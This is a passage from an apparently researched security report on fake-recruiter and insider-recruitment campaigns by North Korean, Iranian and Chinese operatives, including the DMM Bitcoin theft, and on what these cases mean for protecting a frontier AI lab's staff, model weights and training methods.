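Iranian groups have used the same method as North Korea. In 2020, ClearSky mentioned that an Iranian group was running a large campaign with fake recruiters. Hackread's *Iranian Hackers Use Fake Job Lures to Breach Europe’s Critical Industries* covers later research by Check Point on another Iranian group, Nimbus Manticore, which has used fake job offers against defence, aerospace and telecommunications companies in Europe. This group also aimed to steal sensitive information.

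Google calls the same group UNC1549. SecurityWeek reported that, on servers the group used, Google's analysts found fake job descriptions, recruitment portals and surveys in the names of aerospace, technology and thermal imaging companies, including drone manufacturers. A portal requires less of the patient conversation that ClearSky described, because applicants expect to fill in forms and create an account before they speak to anyone. The surveys could also reach engineers who are happy at work and ignore recruiters, but who might answer a few questions about the industry.

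The attackers can also use AI to choose whom to approach. In February 2026 Google reported that UNC2970, a North Korean government-backed group, had used its Gemini model to gather public information and profile valuable targets. The group usually poses as corporate recruiters to reach defence companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* reports that the group researched major defence and cybersecurity companies and their technical jobs.

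Real recruiters do the same research, so an AI company can't easily recognise the misuse from the questions alone. Google's finding concerns preparation and does not establish that Gemini made any offer more convincing. But ClearSky estimated in 2020 that Lazarus employed dozens of researchers and intelligence staff to run Dream Job, and a model that can summarise public profiles can do some of that work. AI researchers are easy to profile this way because their papers name them and often describe what the team built.

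### How investigators decide who was responsible

Attribution is a judgement about who was behind an operation, and investigators usually state how confident they are in it. ClearSky attributed Dream Job to Lazarus with "high confidence" and explained its reasons at unusual length, so its report is a good example of how investigators reach such a judgement.

Part of the evidence was that more than 11.5 percent of the trojan's code was identical to code that Lazarus commonly uses. Shared code can point to a shared author, because programmers reuse their own work. But they also copy from public sources, and the percentage means little without knowing how much code unrelated programs have in common. The attackers had also compressed their files with a tool that Lazarus often uses. This is a weaker clue because, as ClearSky acknowledged, other groups could obtain the same tool.

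The rest of the evidence concerned behaviour. In 2018, US prosecutors had accused a North Korean citizen of helping Lazarus to attack defence companies, partly through LinkedIn profiles. Lazarus had also impersonated Boeing before. One file had almost the same name as a file from a 2019 attack on an Israeli defence company, and the victims came from the same industry. ClearSky also considered the combination of spying and theft unique to North Korea. Iranian groups pose as recruiters too, and any one of these features could be a coincidence or an imitation, so the attribution depends on finding so many of these features together.

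In this reasoning, later attributions inherit any mistake in the earlier ones they rely on, and more evidence of the same kind does not remove that weakness. ClearSky linked the 2020 attacks to Lazarus partly because they resembled the 2019 attack, which it had linked to Lazarus because the code resembled 2018 samples that McAfee had analysed. Check Point's work in 2026 used similar comparisons, for example a label inside the new malware that also appeared in older Lazarus samples. The South Korean security firm AhnLab, which mapped the operations related to Dream Job, cautioned that some of the connections were unconfirmed, and MITRE says only that Lazarus "likely" conducted the campaign.

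Evidence from outside the security industry strengthens the case that North Korea is behind Dream Job. Shortly after ClearSky's report, CISA and the FBI published details of malware that North Korean hackers had probably used against defence employees in Israel and elsewhere, according to Vumetric's *U.S. Details North Korean Malware Used in Attacks on Defense Organizations* (2020). Governments can use intercepted communications and other secret sources but rarely publish them, so outsiders can't fully check their judgement. Several companies and the US government have reached the same conclusion about Dream Job as a whole over six years, but the attribution of a single new message is less certain.

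### Why the number of victims is uncertain

Nobody knows how many people have received these offers or how many companies have lost data. The summary of ClearSky's report estimates that the hackers infected "several dozens" of companies and organisations, while a later chapter refers to tens of targets, which could include people who deleted the message. ClearSky had observed the trojan's installation in only two cases, so the figure of several dozen infections may be right but is an estimate.

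Israel's defence ministry said it had prevented a Lazarus attack on the country's defence manufacturers, but ClearSky maintained that the attackers had succeeded, as Vumetric's *UK Cybersecurity Firm Says North Korean Attacks on Israel Successful* (2020) reported. They could both be right if they were referring to different companies. Both also had something to gain, since the ministry would want to look competent and ClearSky would want potential customers to take the threat seriously.

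Commercial interest affects emphasis as well as totals. In announcing the Spanish case, ESET called the new trojan the "most worrying aspect" of the attack, and it ended the announcement with a description of its products. A new kind of malware is naturally the main news for a company that sells software to detect malware. An employer might reasonably worry more that an employee ran a stranger's program on a work computer, which would have been a problem with an old trojan too. None of this is a reason to think that ESET invented anything. It based its account of the files and the sequence of events on an examination of the victim's systems. Other specialists can test claims about malware against their own samples, but they have no similar way to test an estimate of how many companies fell for the trick.

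Other factors make the published numbers too low. A security firm mostly sees attacks on its customers and on others who ask it for help. CybersecAsia's *Defense industrial bases face evolving cyber threats in 2026* (2026) notes that Google drew the trends in its defence industry report from its internal data. According to ThreatBeat, Google's report warned that attacks on employees often escape company network monitoring. An offer sent to a private phone leaves nothing in the employer's records, and a company that discovers a theft may choose not to disclose it.

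Adding up the victims in each report would not produce a better total. ESET, McAfee and ClearSky gave different names to what researchers now regard as one campaign, so the same victim could be counted more than once. Nimbus Manticore also has a third name, Smoke Sandstorm. In 2026 Check Point found that Lazarus had broken into some organisations only to use their servers against others, so a list of breached companies would include some that the hackers did not want to spy on. A frontier lab that wants to know how often its staff receive fake offers would learn more by asking them.

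## Contagious Interview: coding tests that carry malware

Contagious Interview is a North Korean campaign in which supposed employers give software developers a job test that contains malware. It became publicly known in November 2023. The pretext resembles that of Operation Dream Job, whose operators choose a defence company and court its engineers, hoping to get into the company's network. But Contagious Interview's operators approach far more people, many of them already looking for work, and mostly want the cryptocurrency on their computers. If a victim has a job, the employer may also lose data, even though the attackers had no particular interest in it.

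*Beware of Contacts through LinkedIn* (2025), a warning from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, says in its subtitle that the attackers want the property of the reader's organisation, not the reader's own. The warning is mainly about Lazarus. Victims of Contagious Interview are more likely to lose their own money first. The two kinds of attack overlap, though, because the employee of the Spanish aerospace company that Lazarus attacked also ran a fake programming test.

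Investigators use many names for this campaign, which can make it look like several. The Hacker News (2026) lists nine besides PurpleBravo, including Famous Chollima, DeceptiveDevelopment and WaterPlum. The names do not always cover exactly the same activity, because each firm defines a group by what it can observe. For example, Recorded Future's *PurpleBravo's Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* describes PurpleBravo as a group that "overlaps" with Contagious Interview.

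### From the first message to the test

The first message usually arrives through social media or a freelance job site (Greig, 2026, *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries*). The sender often claims to represent an AI or blockchain company. In March 2025, Recorded Future identified four LinkedIn profiles of supposed developers and recruiters that very probably belonged to the group. All four claimed to be from Odessa, Ukraine, and sought victims in South Asia, for reasons the firm could not determine. One of them sent a developer a document much like one a real company would send, describing a cryptocurrency project, the vacancy and the steps leading to a practical interview.

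In the practical interview, the candidate downloads a software project, often from the code-sharing website GitHub, and has to run it to complete an exercise. Malware hidden in the project then searches for saved passwords and for cryptocurrency wallets, the programs that hold the keys to a person's digital money. Some of the group's tools also copy documents and source code, record what the victim types and let the operators control the computer remotely.

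Another version of the attack doesn't involve a coding test. The website asks the candidate to record a short video answer, reports a fault with the camera, and offers a fix that has them paste instructions into the computer's command window, which installs the malware. Security analysts call this trick ClickFix. It can catch an applicant for a job in finance or policy as easily as an engineer. Employers can tell all staff never to paste in instructions from an interview site, and this is easier to forbid than coding tests because no genuine interview site needs applicants to do it.

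### Why ordinary security advice fails

No similar rule works for coding tests. Standard security advice is not to run programs from strangers, but an employer has good reason to give a candidate an unfamiliar project and ask for changes, to see how the candidate works. The candidate then has to run the project to show that the changes work.

Reading the code before running it may not protect a candidate. Saher Naumaan and Carlos Rubio of Proofpoint examined fake tests from the spring of 2026 and found that, in some cases, opening the project in a code editor was enough to start the malware. They also found that the projects looked professional, with realistic structures, working scripts and references to real technical standards. One posed as an archive of well-known cryptocurrency thefts for security researchers, who are used to handling dangerous code but might not expect the archive itself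 to contain malware.

The interview also puts pressure on the candidate, who wants to impress the person who set the test and may be sharing a screen with them under a time limit. Asking for an hour to set up a separate computer could make the candidate look slow or difficult. Kenneth Kinion, chief executive of the security firm Validin, thinks candidates are more likely to run software from someone they take for an interviewer, according to SC Media's *Fake job site aids North Korean hackers*.

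Knowing about such scams does not reliably protect people either. Recorded Future examined data from the computer of one likely PurpleBravo operator and found a meeting application that others had reported as malicious. The firm thought the operator had probably installed it but could not tell whether the application had stolen anything.

Developers can still take coding tests if they use a computer with nothing worth stealing on it. Trend Micro explains that the attackers gain access when an applicant runs the code on a personal computer or a production system instead of in an isolated virtual environment, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Setting one up takes time, and it protects candidates only if they don't log in to their usual accounts from inside it. An honest employer can spare candidates the setup by providing an online workspace for the test.

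### A fake company with real staff

A reporter for the news site Indicator went through one of these interviews, for an engineering job at a company that claimed to build "decentralized finance" software. The reporter had no engineering experience, and their LinkedIn profile described a journalist who investigates digital deception, but neither of the two men on the video call seemed to mind. One, who gave his name as Anthony Lander and said he was in Miami, explained that the reporter would do a live coding exercise. The project for the exercise contained a hidden program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

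The operators had hired freelancers in the Philippines, Nigeria, Colombia and Bangladesh who did not know whom they were working for. These workers conducted the video interviews, tracked candidates and answered questions from applicants who had become suspicious. One man, a government employee in Bangladesh, was apparently hired to obtain LinkedIn profiles. The operators paid the freelancers in cryptocurrency, gave them scripts and coached them to seem more professional. Their boss used several names, wrote stilted English and never appeared on camera or spoke on a call.

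Asking for a video call is therefore a weak test of a recruiter, because the interviewer may be a real person who sincerely believes in the company. Looking for signs that an interviewer is North Korean does not help either. The men's indifference to the reporter's lack of experience was a better clue, but a candidate with the right skills would not have seen it.

The arrangement was also risky for the operators, because any freelancer could leak information. Indicator spoke to six of them and obtained internal messages, documents and payment addresses. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, reviewed some of the material and called the operation "almost certainly North Korean". Google's analysts found overlaps with UNC5975, their name for a financially motivated North Korean group that mainly targets cryptocurrency businesses. TRM Labs analysed two of the cryptocurrency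 wallets. These specialists worked at least partly from the reporter's files, so their judgements are not wholly independent, but they looked at different kinds of evidence.

Hutchins had not expected a full interview process to raise the infection rate enough to justify the expense. The operators paid for one anyway, which suggests they disagreed.

### The evidence that AI workers are targets

In November 2025, Validin found a fake job platform that advertised positions at real AI and cryptocurrency companies. According to its report *Inside DPRK's Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025), the platform copied the look of Lever, a real recruitment service, and displayed dozens of invented vacancies at Anthropic. These covered business development, product management, research and finance, so the platform also targeted people who weren't engineers.

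The application form asked for the candidate's current employer, phone number, CV and links to their published code. The final step was a video introduction, which led to the fake camera repair. Only people with a valid invitation code reached the malware. Other visitors could still fill in the form, and the operators would then know where they worked and what they worked on.

Validin gives several reasons why AI staff would be attractive targets. They are often hired remotely, their computers tend to have broad permissions, and their employers have model weights and unreleased research. North Korea also has military and financial uses for AI. These reasons are plausible, but Validin is inferring a motive from what AI staff have, and it does not report that the operators took any research. The "AI talent" in the title was also only part of a broader target, since Anthropic was the only frontier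 lab among the nine companies that Validin names as supposed partners of the platform, and most of the others dealt in cryptocurrency.

The listings also targeted people who wanted to work for Anthropic, not its current staff. These people could include staff at rival labs. Lyngaas reports in *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* that the operators were trying to gain long-term access to applicants' computers before the applicants joined a company. An applicant who failed to get one job might soon be hired for another.

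To reach an application page, a candidate can follow the link from the employer's website, if they already trust that website's address. Validin advises checking that the page is on the company's official domain, and argues that real companies rarely hold interviews or coding tests anywhere else. That rule is too simple for job seekers, because many real companies take applications through outside services such as Lever.

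Recorded Future identified 20 "potential victim organizations" from internet traffic between August 2024 and September 2025. They worked in AI, cryptocurrency, financial services, IT services, marketing and software development. The report doesn't give a number for each sector, so there could be only one AI company among them. The organisations were in ten countries, including India, Italy, Romania and Vietnam, but not the United States or Britain. Recorded Future says it sees only part of the group's activity.

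None of these reports confirms that an AI worker was a victim. Validin names nobody whose computer the platform infected, and the AI companies in Recorded Future's report are only potential victims. The campaign reaches so many developers that some people who work in AI have very probably run one of these tests, but there is no public case of Contagious Interview breaking into a frontier lab.

### How many people the campaign has reached

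The most widely repeated figure, 30,000 infected devices, comes from a joint advisory that Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany published on 18 September 2026. *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026) lists seven agencies behind it, including the FBI, two Japanese bodies and two German intelligence services. According to Greig, the advisory says that between December 2025 and July 2026 WaterPlum infected at least 30,000 devices across 100 countries and took funds or credentials from about 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. The infections average more than 100 devices a day.

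These numbers are better supported than most estimates by a single security firm. Japan's National Police Agency, in *北朝鮮サイバー攻撃グループ「WaterPlum」(ウォータープラム)及び北朝鮮IT労働者に関する我が国、米国、豪州及びドイツによるパブリック・アトリビューションについて* (2026), says the findings came from companies and from investigations by its own cyber unit and regional forces. Japanese police had also found the group's malware on victims' devices. However, the numbers count devices rather than people, so someone with two infected laptops counts twice. A researcher's test machine may also be hard to tell from a real victim's.

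The operators did not necessarily empty all 7,000 wallets, because the figure covers theft of "funds or credentials". Greig puts the total theft at more than $10.5 million, and *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* (Mascellino, 2026) puts it slightly higher. Either way, the average is about $1,500 per wallet, which is small beside the largest cryptocurrency thefts. Even if every wallet came from a different device, more than three quarters of the infected computers yielded no wallet. Those computers may still have held passwords, code or an employer's files.

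Earlier counts were much lower. In *Contagious Interview*, Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion found more than 230 victims between January and March 2025 and thought the true number was probably much higher. Their count covers only those months and only the operators who used ClickFix, so the difference between 230 and 30,000 does not measure how fast the campaign grew. Recorded Future reported 3,136 internet addresses linked to likely targets. This is not a count of victims, because an address can serve a whole office or change from week to week, and a target may never have run the test.

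In June 2026, Naumaan and Rubio described UNK_DeadDrop, which may be a separate group. Over six weeks in April and May it sent more than 250 emails to people at almost 100 organisations, most of them in the United States. These figures do not show how many people opened the test. The senders posed as companies hiring developers, including a pharmacy, a mortgage service and a telehealth firm. Later they asked recipients to review an open-source project and said that those who fixed its faults might get a job. The last emails offered work on a system that would let AI agents make payments.

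The analysts list AI engineers who work in cryptocurrency among UNK_DeadDrop's targets, along with software developers and security researchers. They consider the group very likely aligned with North Korea. Its methods are so similar to those of Contagious Interview that they think it possible, or even likely, that the same operators changed their approach. They treat the two as separate groups because they saw no shared infrastructure, and because UNK_DeadDrop used different malware and sent unsolicited emails instead of arranging interviews on social media.

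This is nearly the opposite of the operation that Indicator investigated, in which the hackers paid people to hold long interviews. Bulk email costs less per target and gives a candidate fewer chances to notice something wrong with the recruiter, but it also gives an employer a better chance to intervene. Proofpoint protects organisations' email, so many of the messages it saw presumably went to work accounts, where a filter could stop them.

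### What an infected candidate exposes at work

A malicious coding test endangers the candidate's employer most directly when the candidate takes it on a work computer. Recorded Future thinks this probably happened in several cases. Many of the affected organisations supplied IT services or developers to other companies and advertised large numbers of customers. An infection at such a supplier can spread to customers whose own staff never spoke to a fake recruiter. In the 2024 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange DMM Bitcoin, the deceived employee worked for Ginco, a wallet software supplier.

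People may use a work computer for a coding test because it is faster or already has the right software. JPCERT/CC has raised concerns about employees using LinkedIn on work machines, but banning the site would only move the conversation to a phone. Banning recruitment tests on those machines still leaves staff free to talk to recruiters.

A personal laptop is often connected to work too. An engineer may read work email on it at weekends, or use a browser that syncs saved passwords between computers. Malware can also steal an open browser session, even if the engineer logged in with a passkey. The lab can prevent this by accepting logins to sensitive systems only from computers it manages. Recorded Future similarly recommends that contractors use company-managed devices or a secure virtual desktop, and advises against letting developers work on their own machines at all. Supplying extra laptops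 is expensive for a small company but a minor cost for a frontier lab, though researchers who like to work on their own computers will dislike the rule.

A recruit's device can also be infected before they are hired. Greig reports that hackers in a similar campaign from April 2026 kept access to victims' devices in the hope that another technology firm would hire the victims. At least one blockchain company has confirmed that a version of this tactic led to a damaging theft. The new employer might do everything right during its own hiring and still let an intruder in when a recruit logs in from home on the first day. The recruit would have no reason to mention a test taken for a different company months earlier, particularly if it had seemed to go well.

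An attack is more likely to take documents, configuration files and source code than model weights. At least one of the programs that Recorded Future analysed prioritises these files and skips very large ones when it searches a computer for things to copy, and a lab's weights would not normally be on an engineer's laptop anyway. The stolen files could contain a training method or a password to a more sensitive system. An operator with remote access could also search by hand, but would first have to notice that one computer among thousands belonged to someone at a frontier lab. The fake platform's application form includes a question about the applicant's current employer, which would make that much easier.

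The campaign can also affect a lab's own hiring. Greig reports that other North Korean operatives used identity documents stolen from victims to get jobs elsewhere. The joint advisory attributes WaterPlum and several of the false-worker schemes to the same North Korean body, the General Bureau of the Munitions Industry Department. Recorded Future tracks the two operations separately but found signs that some individuals take part in both. A developer who sends identity papers to a fake employer may therefore supply the documents that another operative later uses to apply to a lab. Because the documents are genuine, they would pass a check that looks only for forgeries.

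## DMM Bitcoin: one deceived employee and a $308 million theft

In May 2024, North Korean hackers stole 4,502.9 bitcoin, then worth $308 million, from the Japanese cryptocurrency exchange DMM Bitcoin. They got in by giving a fake job test to an employee of Ginco, which supplied DMM's wallet software. The sum is almost thirty times the $10.5 million that authorities attribute to eight months of the much broader Contagious Interview campaign.

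The public account comes from a December 2024 joint statement by the FBI, the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center and Japan's National Police Agency. The agencies attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. The *Alert* from Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, describes TraderTraitor as part of Lazarus, the group behind Operation Dream Job.

### From the test to the theft

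In late March 2024, a North Korean operative posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted a Ginco employee who had access to the company's wallet management system, according to Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto’s DMM* (2024). The operative sent a link to a pre-employment test on GitHub that contained a malicious script. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) reports that the employee copied the code to a personal GitHub page and the hackers gained initial access.

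In the agencies' timeline, the next step came about seven weeks later, in mid-May, when the hackers used data from a stolen browser session to pose as the employee, according to The Hacker News (2024). This got them into Ginco's unencrypted internal communications system. In late May they "likely" used that access to alter a genuine transaction request from a DMM employee, according to the agencies, as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Japan, US blame North Koreans for US$300mil crypto theft* (2024). The bitcoin went to wallets that the hackers controlled.

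The agencies are therefore slightly less certain about how the money was taken than about who took it. They do not mention a stolen private key, the secret number that authorises transfers from a wallet. The Paypers' *Japan based crypto exchange DMM Bitcoin is set to liquidate* had attributed the loss to "private key theft", but that article appeared before the official account. If the agencies are right, the hackers may never have held DMM's key, because a transfer that DMM itself had started could have delivered the coins to them.

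In October 2025 the MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, gave the same account without the word "likely". Its report, *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), adds that the hackers connected to Ginco's internal network after compromising the employee's device. The group cites the FBI's statement and information from its member governments, so the firmer wording could reflect new evidence or just a shorter summary.

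### Why this case is unusually clear

The DMM case is one of the few public cases that connect a recruiter's first message to a specific loss. Investigators named both companies involved, dated the first contact and gave the loss to a tenth of a bitcoin. In the Spanish aerospace case, ESET described the programming test that let Lazarus into the company but did not report what the hackers took. The figures for Contagious Interview cover thousands of devices and wallets, but not any single employer's losses.

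Outsiders could check the amount because bitcoin transfers appear on a public ledger. Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, valued the theft at $305 million on the day DMM announced it, according to AFP's *Japan crypto exchange says lost $300 mn bitcoin in 'leak'*.

The attribution also rests on a police investigation, not just one security firm's comparison of malware. The cyber unit of a regional police bureau and the Tokyo police investigated the method, according to the Financial Services Agency's *北朝鮮を背景とするサイバー攻撃グループ TraderTraitor によるサイバー攻撃について* (2024), an alert issued with the police and Japan's cybersecurity centre. The United States, Japan and South Korea repeated the attribution in a January 2025 joint statement, published by Japan's economy ministry, METI (2025). The statement shows that the three governments agree, but it is not a second investigation.

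The stolen bitcoin were customers' deposits, as Japan's finance minister confirmed in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi* (2024).

### Why DMM paid for a test that a Ginco employee took

DMM had entrusted Ginco with deposits and withdrawals, according to The Japan Times. An intruder in Ginco's systems could therefore affect transfers of DMM customers' coins. DMM could not filter a LinkedIn message to a Ginco employee, and it did not choose the computer on which that employee opened the test. DMM's own employee had apparently made an ordinary request.

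Exchanges hire such suppliers partly so that a break-in at the exchange does not expose everything, since a supplier can hold the keys and run the wallet software separately. But one supplier may serve many exchanges, which makes its staff valuable targets. MSMT links three of TraderTraitor's thefts to such suppliers: Ginco in the DMM case, Safe{Wallet} in the theft from the Dubai exchange Bybit, and Liminal in the theft from the Indian exchange WazirX.

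These three thefts were worth about $2 billion, more than three quarters of the roughly $2.58 billion that TraderTraitor stole in 14 thefts between January 2024 and September 2025, according to MSMT's tables. Bybit alone lost $1.46 billion, so that share depends heavily on one theft. The supplier's role is less certain in the WazirX theft. Each transfer there needed four signatures, three from WazirX and one from Liminal. Investigators found no evidence that hackers had compromised the three devices WazirX used, and outside researchers could only speculate about how the signers came to approve a harmful change.

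If that speculation is right, four people or systems approved a request that was not what it appeared to be. A fifth signature would help little if that signer also relied on a falsified request. Approvers need a way to check the details outside the system an intruder may have altered, such as calling the person who made the request.

A frontier lab also depends on companies whose hiring and training it does not control, including cloud providers, software vendors and contractors. It cannot warn everyone who works for them about fake recruiters, but it can find out which outside accounts can change its most sensitive systems, remove access the suppliers do not need, and have its own staff confirm the remaining high-risk actions. Confirming each action takes time, so it is practical for moving model weights but not for every software update.

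### What happened to DMM

DMM detected the loss at about 13:26 on Friday 31 May 2024. The same day, the regulator ordered it to report on the causes and on compensation. DMM suspended some services, including new account openings, and obtained enough bitcoin to replace what it had lost, with support from its parent group.

On 26 September the regulator ordered DMM to improve its business. Inspectors had found that a few people held most of the authority over running the systems and managing their security, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's DMM Gets Biz Improvement Order over Bitcoin Loss*. DMM had also broken the regulator's guidelines by failing to store its private keys in separate places. The Financial Services Agency's *FSA Weekly Review No.605* (2024) describes "material issues" in how the company managed system risk and the risk of losing cryptocurrency. The review dates the theft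 to 13 May, probably in error, since DMM and the investigators both put it at the end of the month.

The order came three months before the public learned about Ginco. It assesses DMM's controls in general and does not explain the theft. When a few people can both run a system and oversee its security, fewer colleagues are in a position to notice a mistake. But storing keys separately would not necessarily have stopped hackers who altered a request without taking the keys. The regulator held DMM responsible for its controls even though the deceived person worked elsewhere.

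DMM had until 28 October to submit a plan. On 2 December it announced that it would transfer all customer accounts and assets to another exchange, SBI VC Trade, by March 2025. The company had replaced its customers' coins, but it still closed, which MSMT attributes to the size of the loss.

### What the Japanese authorities changed

On the day of the order, Japan's Financial Services Agency asked every exchange in the country to inspect itself. Its *暗号資産の流出リスクへの対応等に関する注意喚起及び自主点検要請について* (2024) said that keeping keys offline was not enough, and that transfers should involve several people who could check one another. It asked exchanges to consider sending coins only to approved destinations, and to keep long-term holdings separate from coins they might soon move. Exchanges also had to assess the risks of using an outside company's wallet and keep records good enough for a quick investigation.

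A list of approved wallets might have helped DMM, because the bitcoin went to wallets that DMM would have had no reason to approve. But the list would have had to be enforced somewhere the hackers could not change.

JVCEA, the industry's self-regulatory body, checked its members twice, first in September 2024 and again after the authorities explained the cause of the theft in December. Its *流出事故の発生を受けた再発防止の取り組みについて* (2025) proposed changes to its rules on outside contractors, wallets and withdrawals, and on how exchanges work with outside organisations in an emergency. The proposals came more than a year after the theft, so an exchange that waited for them would have kept following the old rules until then.

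The December 2024 alert has the most relevant advice for someone who receives a job test. It advises staff not to run unfamiliar code on a work computer, or at least to do so in a virtual machine, and not to use a private computer for sensitive work systems without permission. It also tells them to be suspicious of anyone who rushes them into running code, to save screenshots of the sender's profile and messages, and to ask for a video call and distrust someone who repeatedly refuses. A refusal may be a useful clue, but a successful call proves little, given the hired interviewers Indicator found.

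Some of the alert's advice to administrators applies to the weeks between the test and the theft. It recommends looking for account activity that could not have come from the employee's work computer, such as activity while that computer is off or a connection from a machine the company did not issue. This can catch an intruder who is using a stolen session. The alert also suggests watching for logins at unusual hours, but that would produce many false alarms at a lab where researchers start and check long experiments at night. Comparing logins with the state of the employee's computer is more precise, but it requires the lab to manage the computer and collect its records.

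In April 2026, the Financial Services Agency wrote in *暗号資産交換業等におけるサイバーセキュリティ強化に向けた取組方針* (2026) that recent thefts often began with deception or a break-in at a contractor and did not always involve a stolen key. Some attackers had prepared for a long time without the exchange noticing. The agency planned to consider security requirements for contractors and to test several exchanges' live systems during 2026 with simulated attacks on people and procedures as well as technology. It also commissioned Deloitte Tohmatsu's *暗号資産関連業者におけるサイバーセキュリティの課題と対策に関する研究調査* (2026), which maps the industry's suppliers and compares the weaknesses exposed by foreign thefts with existing security rules.

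### Cryptocurrency keys and model weights

A bitcoin private key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper. The terabyte-sized file of weights that Anthropic's security chief was guarding is about 30 billion times as large. This helps the defender, because a very large copy takes longer to leave a network and is easier to notice. A lab can slow the copy down with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. The file's size gives no protection if the lab neither limits nor monitors outgoing data.

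The DMM case also shows why the large size of model weights protects them only partly. The hackers probably succeeded by interfering with a transfer that someone was entitled to make, so how well DMM had hidden its key would not have mattered. A lab that guards where its weights are stored has a similar gap if it doesn't protect the process by which staff approve a copy. It can borrow the idea of approved destinations and let weights go only to machines on a list that no single person or supplier can change.

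The other main difference is that a lab may not notice a theft. Stolen coins leave the owner's wallet, and DMM knew of its loss the same day, but copying model weights leaves the original in place. The model still answers its users, no customer finds an empty account, and no public ledger records the copy. The lab has to learn of the theft from its own records, from an informant or from the copy turning up somewhere else. The Japanese regulator wanted records for investigating a known theft, but a lab would also need them to detect one. The lab also needs to store them centrally because malware may erase the records on an infected computer, as the December alert points out.

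DMM noticed the theft quickly, but the hackers had reached the Ginco employee two months earlier, and the bitcoin was already gone. Seeing stolen coins on a public ledger does not return them. MSMT reports that North Korea had converted all the proceeds of the Bybit theft into ordinary money by September 2025. An employee who reports a strange coding test on the day they take it gives the security team a chance to act before anything is stolen. Such a report matters more to a lab than to an exchange because the lab may get no later warning.

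Stolen model weights are also harder to compensate for than stolen bitcoin. Bitcoins are interchangeable, so DMM could replace its customers' deposits with money from its parent group. A lab whose weights someone has copied still has the model, but it cannot buy back exclusive control. The theft could also harm people who were never the lab's customers, since a thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions. A lab therefore has to put more of its effort into prevention than an exchange, which can hold reserves against a theft.

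Unpublished training methods are in some ways harder to protect than either asset, because they can be as easy to pass on as a key and, as with model weights, the owner still has them after a theft. An egress limit would not stop someone from stealing them.

Coin thefts are easier to notice than copied files, so the public also learns more about them. Investigators could work backwards from DMM's missing coins to a LinkedIn message, but a lab that had not noticed the copying would have no reason to investigate.

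## GE Aviation and paid consulting: recruiting people as sources

Between 2013 and 2018 Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), sought aviation technology by inviting foreign engineers to lecture in China. Unlike the hackers who robbed DMM Bitcoin, who needed an employee to run a program, Xu mostly needed engineers to talk, though the case against him also included evidence of computer hacking. American courts have heard cases against several people who recruited or sold secrets for China, so the public can read what the recruiters asked for, in what order and at what price.

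### The invitation to Nanjing

In March 2017 David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite engine fan blades, received an invitation on LinkedIn to speak at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The sender, Chen Feng, claimed to run the university's international exchange office. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), Chen offered to cover the travel costs and suggested a talk on composites in aircraft engines. Zheng agreed to speak that May, when he would be in China to visit family. He told Chen that he could not discuss his own work or share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation.

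This was the first chance to recognise the approach as recruitment. The offer to pay Zheng's fare proved little on its own, because universities often do this for visiting speakers. The topic was more concerning, because GE's composite blades gave it a large advantage over competitors. Zheng mentioned the restrictions, so he evidently saw the conflict, but he dealt with it alone. A security team could have checked who Chen was and compared his message with other invitations.

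GE had another chance to intervene before Zheng left, when he downloaded five of its export-controlled training documents without authorisation and saved them on his personal computer. A company that monitors downloads can ask an employee about an unusual one. GE would have found these downloads easier to judge if it had known that Zheng was about to lecture in China.

The next sign came during the visit. Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who called himself "Qu Hui" and posed as a director of the provincial science association. After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for his travel and presentation, and Zheng understood that the money came from Xu. A speaker has reason to wonder why someone outside the university is paying. Xu later told Zheng he was welcome to return and give more talks.

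Before these visits, Xu met Chinese aviation experts, who learned which technology to ask about. The experts then met the visitor, and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask next. An AI researcher who speaks abroad also expects detailed questions, and can't tell whether someone compiled them in advance. The safest preparation is to decide before the trip which subjects are off limits, because that is hard to do in front of an audience.

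Xu's targets included employees of Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran, and he generally chose people with connections to China. It would be a mistake for a lab to respond by treating its Chinese-born staff as suspects, because that would give some of the most likely targets a reason not to report an approach.

### The meeting in Belgium

The FBI began investigating Zheng's trip and interviewed him in November 2017. He agreed to help and later signed an agreement that protected him from prosecution. At the FBI's direction, he told Chen and Xu that he wanted to take part in another exchange.

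Xu's requests became much more specific. He asked Zheng for a directory of every file on his computer, explained how to create one, and warned him not to send sensitive material from his GE email address. After receiving the directory, Xu asked him to copy GE files to a portable drive and bring his work computer to their next meeting. Each request was a strong warning sign, since someone hosting a lecture doesn't need a list of all the files on the speaker's computer. But Zheng was working with the FBI by then, so we can't tell from this case whether he would have recognised these signs without help.

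Zheng told Xu that he could not visit China that spring because GE was sending him to Europe. Xu agreed to meet him in Belgium and proposed a coffee shop where other GE employees would not see them. Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague in April 2018 at the FBI's request. Xu had blank memory cards, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. Investigators also recovered hundreds of photographs, including some of Zheng and his family and one of a handwritten note with detailed questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades.

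Zheng's cooperation made the arrest possible. American investigators could not have seized Xu in Nanjing, and he travelled to Europe because he believed his source was about to deliver. The arrest also gave investigators his four phones, which contained messages about his attempts to obtain secrets from other companies. Someone remotely wiped one of the phones soon afterwards.

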